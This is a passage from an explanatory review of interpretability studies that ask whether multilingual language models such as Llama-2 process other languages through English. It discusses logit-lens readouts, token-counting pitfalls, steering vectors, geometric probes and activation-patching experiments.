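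The main results are for Chinese because Llama-2's vocabulary contains many whole Chinese words. The researchers chose 139 single-token words with single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its translation directly from the lens.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly and overtook it in about the last five layers. The pattern was similar for German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B.

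Chinese repetition was an exception, with the probability of Chinese rising alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues suggest tokenization as a reason, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but in the repetition task Estonian also had a higher probability than English in the intermediate layers.

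### A concept near an English row

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama-2 as working in a "concept space", and do not conclude that the model translates into English and back. In their view, a concept's vector lies near all the tokens that can express it, but nearest to the English ones because so much of the training data is in English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the target language.

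In the three-dimensional toy vocabulary, the rows for "dog" and 犬 are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1), and the third coordinate separates the languages. The state (2, −1, 0) is zero in that coordinate, but it scores 2 for "dog" and 1.6 for 犬. The lens therefore ranks the English word first even though the state contains no information about language.

The softmax can turn a small difference of this kind into a large difference in probability. In Llama-2 70B, normalized states have a length of about 90, and unembedding rows have an average length of 1.52. If we ignore the learned gain and treat all rows as equally long, a token's score is about 137 times its cosine similarity with the state. If the English word's cosine is just 0.02 higher than the Chinese word's, the English word is about 15 times as probable. A readout can therefore look almost entirely English even when the state is nearly as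 close to the Chinese row as to the English one.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the states align with the unembedding rows as a whole, relative to how closely the rows align with one another. In the 70B model, this "token energy" stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the readout switched from English to Chinese. Much of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions with little influence on the next-token scores, where the model could store context or the target language. But a model that translated into English could store the same information alongside the English word, so low token energy does not rule out such translation.

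### Counting every token that can begin a word

Most words in most languages are not single tokens, and even a single-token word can often begin with a shorter piece. Wendler and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all possible first tokens:

```
P(language) = sum of P(t) over all tokens t that can begin the word in that language
```

The sum for "flower" includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. The sum for 花 includes the character's own token and the byte E8, which also begins thousands of other characters.

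This rule can favor one language over another. Short tokens can also begin unrelated words, so "f" counts toward "flower" even if the model is about to write "fish". A language with more possible first tokens also collects more probability by default. If "flower" has eight and 花 has two, a uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens gives English 0.025% and Chinese 0.006%. That difference is too small to see in a plot, but if researchers rescale the probabilities so that the candidate languages add up to 100%, English gets 80%. Rescaled results are therefore unreliable in early layers, where the lens assigns very little probability to any candidate language.

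A readout can also be ambiguous when words in two languages begin with the same token. "Photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with "photo", so Wendler and colleagues discarded target words that share a first token with their English translation. A source word could also inflate the English score, since "fleur" and "flower" both begin with "fl". But they report that the source language's probability was zero throughout the translation task, so source words are unlikely to explain their results.

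Counting only one translation of a word can also understate a language's probability. The French words for "shop" include "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". If a model divides a probability of 60% evenly among them, a researcher who looks for only one finds 20%. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) replaced single translations with lists of synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. These lists correct the undercount, but they favor English if the English lists are more complete than the others. Dumas and colleagues also made sure that no first token counted for two languages.

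Zhong and colleagues score the whole word instead. They feed the correct tokens to the model one at a time and multiply the probabilities the lens gives them at a chosen layer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word scores 0.125. This rule avoids false matches from "f", but it tends to penalize languages whose words the tokenizer splits more finely.

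### Models with less English in their training

If an English readout reflects the training data, it should weaken in models trained on less English. Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2 with two kinds of models for each of four languages. For Japanese, one was Swallow, a version of Llama-2 further trained on 90% Japanese and 10% English text. The other was LLM-jp-3, trained from scratch on about 46% English and 49% Japanese text.

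On Japanese cloze prompts, Llama-2's intermediate readouts were in English, Swallow's mixed English and Japanese, and LLM-jp-3's were mostly in Japanese. When LLM-jp-3 translated from French to Chinese, the lens returned the Japanese form of "preparation", 準備, before the simplified Chinese 准备. Across translation tasks, the Japanese models' readouts gave Japanese words a higher probability in earlier layers when the source language was closer to Japanese, and in later layers when the target language was closer.

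These results show that English is not a necessary intermediate step for language models in general. They do not establish that a model with a Japanese readout is working in Japanese, because the concept space of a model trained on a lot of Japanese should also lie nearer to the unembedding rows for Japanese tokens.

An experiment on cultural knowledge avoids part of this problem because the English and Japanese answers have different meanings. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions in each language about "our country". When asked in Japanese, Llama-2 favored the answer for the United States through most of its middle layers, while the two Japanese models began favoring the answer for Japan earlier. In one case, Llama-2's final answer was that the official language of "our country" was English. The English readout here matches a difference in content. But Llama-2 was also trained on far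 less text about Japan, which could produce both the American answers and the English readouts without one causing the other.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced multilingual mixture. They used the synonym lists from Dumas and colleagues in 13 languages, with a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, words from several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was not part of the task. Llama 3.1 8B showed mainly English until the end. Across all 54 translation tasks, the two models differed significantly in 8 of the 13 languages.

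English still had the highest probability in Aya's intermediate layers, despite the balanced training mixture. But English was also the source language in the main example, which makes the English readout ambiguous. The Japanese readout is ambiguous because Japanese and Chinese share characters. For example, the Japanese word for "heart", 心臓, begins with the same character as the Chinese 心脏. The lists are designed to minimize such overlaps, but any that remain would count as Japanese.

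A third model in the study, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, produced mostly Chinese readouts even when translating from English. Its developers had trained it on large amounts of Chinese text and added about 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary. Either change could make Chinese words more prominent in the readout, so a cleaner comparison would keep the vocabulary fixed. Jinnai's comparison of a model trained to reason in Japanese with its base model comes close to this, though Jinnai describes logit-lens results as suggestive, not causal.

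### Steering with English vectors

Translation and cloze prompts call for one particular word, but in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) let four larger models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They checked whether the lens returned the English equivalent of each word in 720 generated sentences per model. For Mandarin, it did so for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B.

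Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In one French sentence about a boat on a lake, Llama's readouts contained "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English versions of "du" or "le". Some words that appear to be English are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, and Schut and colleagues marked these separately in their results. The measure covers only English, so a useful control would be to count how often German equivalents appear while the model writes French.

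They then tested whether English vectors can steer text in other languages. For each of 72 words, they derived a topic vector from sentences in one language and added it while the model continued a prompt in the same or another language. They counted steering as successful if the model used the word and the text remained coherent. English vectors generally worked better than vectors from any other language, including the language of the output.

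Schut and colleagues argue that steering vectors from all languages would work equally well if the models had a universal concept space. This assumes that researchers can estimate a concept equally well in every language. A model that has read mostly English may represent English sentences more accurately, so averaging their hidden states would give a cleaner version of the same shared concept. The steering results therefore don't settle whether the models have a universal concept space. In another experiment, theyask the same question about a capital city in two languages and mix the resulting hidden states. Accuracy changed little, but the models tended to answer in English.

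Steering is more informative about whether models benefit from states that resemble English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared the probabilities that the lens gave to multiple-choice answers in English and in the language of the prompt. In the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the English answers had higher probabilities in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the answers in the prompt's language had higher probabilities from layer 22 onward. For several models and tests, accuracy was lower in the languages where the readouts were less English.

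To test whether this matters, Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between hidden states for English questions and the same questions in another language. Adding this average difference improved the smaller models' answers, and subtracting it clearly worsened them. So the models use some information along this direction. But the direction includes every average difference between the two versions, such as how the tokenizer splits them or how reliably the model understands them, so it may not correspond to English words.

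### Three probes on the same states

Studies may disagree because they use different models or prompts. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, ruled this out by applying three probes to the same hidden states, with up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens, and the second was a tuned lens fitted to a balanced mixture of all 27 languages. The third was a geometric probe that does not use the unembedding. For each language and layer, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to hidden states from up to 100 texts, then calculates which language's distribution a new state most likely belongs to.

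On translation prompts with known answers, summing over first tokens gave the familiar result that English competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23, and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Open-ended text has no list of expected words, so the researchers generated short continuations from the intermediate layers through each lens and used a classifier to identify their language.

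The plain logit lens then assigned much more probability to English than the other two probes did, which favored the languages of the task. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric probe was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, particularly 50% to 75% of the way through the layers. The two probes gave more similar results on Apertus, although the geometric probe sometimes favored a language other than English or the language of the prompt.

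The two probes also disagreed during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared the geometric probe with logit-lens continuations at ten points in the training of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and the probes rarely selected the same language at any stage. The vocabulary does not change during training, so the changes they found in each probe's results must come from what the models learned.

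The probes can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the toy state is (2, −1, 0.3), and the third coordinate is typically close to 0.3 for Japanese text and close to 0 for English text. The geometric probe then classifies the state as Japanese. The lens returns English because the third coordinate is too small to put 犬, which scores 1.9, ahead of "dog", which scores 2.

None of the three is a neutral reference. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match a Chinese output could remove the English signal they were looking for. The geometric probe can pick up any trace of the input's language, whether or not later layers use it, and it might also respond to script or tokenization. Bayazit and colleagues address this concern with consistent results across subjects such as science and the humanities, but changing the subject of a question does not change its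 script.

They conclude that they "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". An English readout from the logit lens is repeatable, but it shows how the hidden state aligns with the unembedding.

### Moving the language and the concept separately

Activation patching can test what later layers do with a hidden state. Dumas and colleagues ran Llama-2 7B on pairs of translation prompts. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

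| Layer of the patch | What the model tends to output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| About 16 to 31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

In the middle row, the patch changes the language but not the concept, so information about the output language reaches the last position before the concept does. A patch can also change only the concept. When Dumas and colleagues instead patched the position of the word to be translated, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

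This leaves open whether the model has one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language and translates directly between each pair. To test this, the researchers averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian source words, then inserted the average into a prompt that translates from French to Chinese. If each language had its own representation, the average should be a confusing mixture. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more probable than with a single source prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement does not come just from averaging more examples.

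The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also define a concept from its average representation across several languages about as well as from the word itself. The words were mostly simple, concrete nouns, so the result may not hold for concepts that exist in only one language.

This is strong evidence that languages share representations, but it does not show that the shared representation is neutral between languages. If Llama-2 converted all five source words into something like the English word "book", the five states would be similar, and averaging them would work just as well.

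### English before content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, applied patching to whole sentences. They looked for passages that a model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last-position state from the successful run into the failing one, then repeated this with the state from an unrelated passage and with the average over many passages. If all three states produce the same change, that change cannot depend on the content of the passage.

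When the successful run was a translation into English, patching Gemma-3-4B before layer 15 did almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, whichever state the researchers used. One layer later, the state from the matching passage began to give better translations than the others. On a reading comprehension test, patching in the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the state from an unrelated question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Related languages such as Swedish and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, separated only at much later layers.

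| Layer where the effect begins | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the passage | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Number of layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |

The logit lens gave similar timings in Gemma. When the model translated from English to Nynorsk, the total probability of Latin-script tokens was near 50% up to layer 15 and reached 81% at layer 17. English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the model translated into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% through layer 23 and reached 38% at layer 24. Patching with states from Russian or Chinese translations likewise took effect mostly between layers 22 and 24.

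This agreement is good evidence that the lens can show when a language signal starts to matter, at least in these layers. It is less clear evidence about whether the model works in English, because the source text in these examples was English and could account for some of the English words.

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. Patching alone does not establish this, since the patched states came from prompts for English output. If all prompts produced the same English default at layer 16, exchanging their states there would not change the output language. The evidence for a default is the lens results and the contrast with Russian and Chinese, which take effect later. The early group also includes other widely used languages in Latin script, which may explain why Italian took effect early, before the concept did, in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

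The English signal is also hard to break down into recognizable parts. Copying or adding whole vectors switched 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs to English, but adding or removing a few sparse autoencoder features the researchers had matched to the languages left the English share between 0% and 5%.

### Where the two interpretations differ

Three findings fit the view that these models pivot through English. In models trained mostly on English, English words appear in the readout even when neither the source nor the target language is English. Vectors derived from English steer text in other languages better than vectors derived from those languages do. Moving hidden states toward their English counterparts also makes smaller models more accurate, while moving them away lowers accuracy. A language-neutral concept space would not obviously give English an advantage in all three cases.

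A proponent of shared concepts can reply that models learn concepts mostly from English text, so English words lie closest to those concepts and English sentences give the cleanest estimates of them. This view also explains why language and concept can change separately, why averaging over five other languages helps, and why the readout becomes more Japanese in models trained on more Japanese text. The French function words in Schut and colleagues' experiment usually had no English counterpart in the readouts of Llama and Aya, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models translate everything into English words.

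Both sides can accept that the lens detects a real state in the later layers and that the model uses it. They disagree about whether an English token in the readout indicates English itself or a concept that lies near an English token's row in the unembedding matrix. Most of the interventions do not address this, because they show that the state matters without showing whether it is specifically English.

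English words with two meanings could provide a more direct test. The French words "chauve-souris" (the animal) and "batte" (for baseball) both translate to "bat" in English, but to "Fledermaus" and "Schläger" in German. A researcher could have the model translate each French word into German, find a layer where the lens returns "bat" for both, and copy the state at that layer from one translation into the other. The German output should switch if the state holds the concept and stay the same if it holds only the English word.

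Even with a switch, English could still have shaped the model's concepts, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues propose. One could test for that influence with distinctions that English usually ignores. Spanish has "pez" for a live fish and "pescado" for fish as food, and Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If the shared space follows English, models should confuse such pairs more often than equally similar pairs that English does distinguish. None of the studies in this section reports either test.
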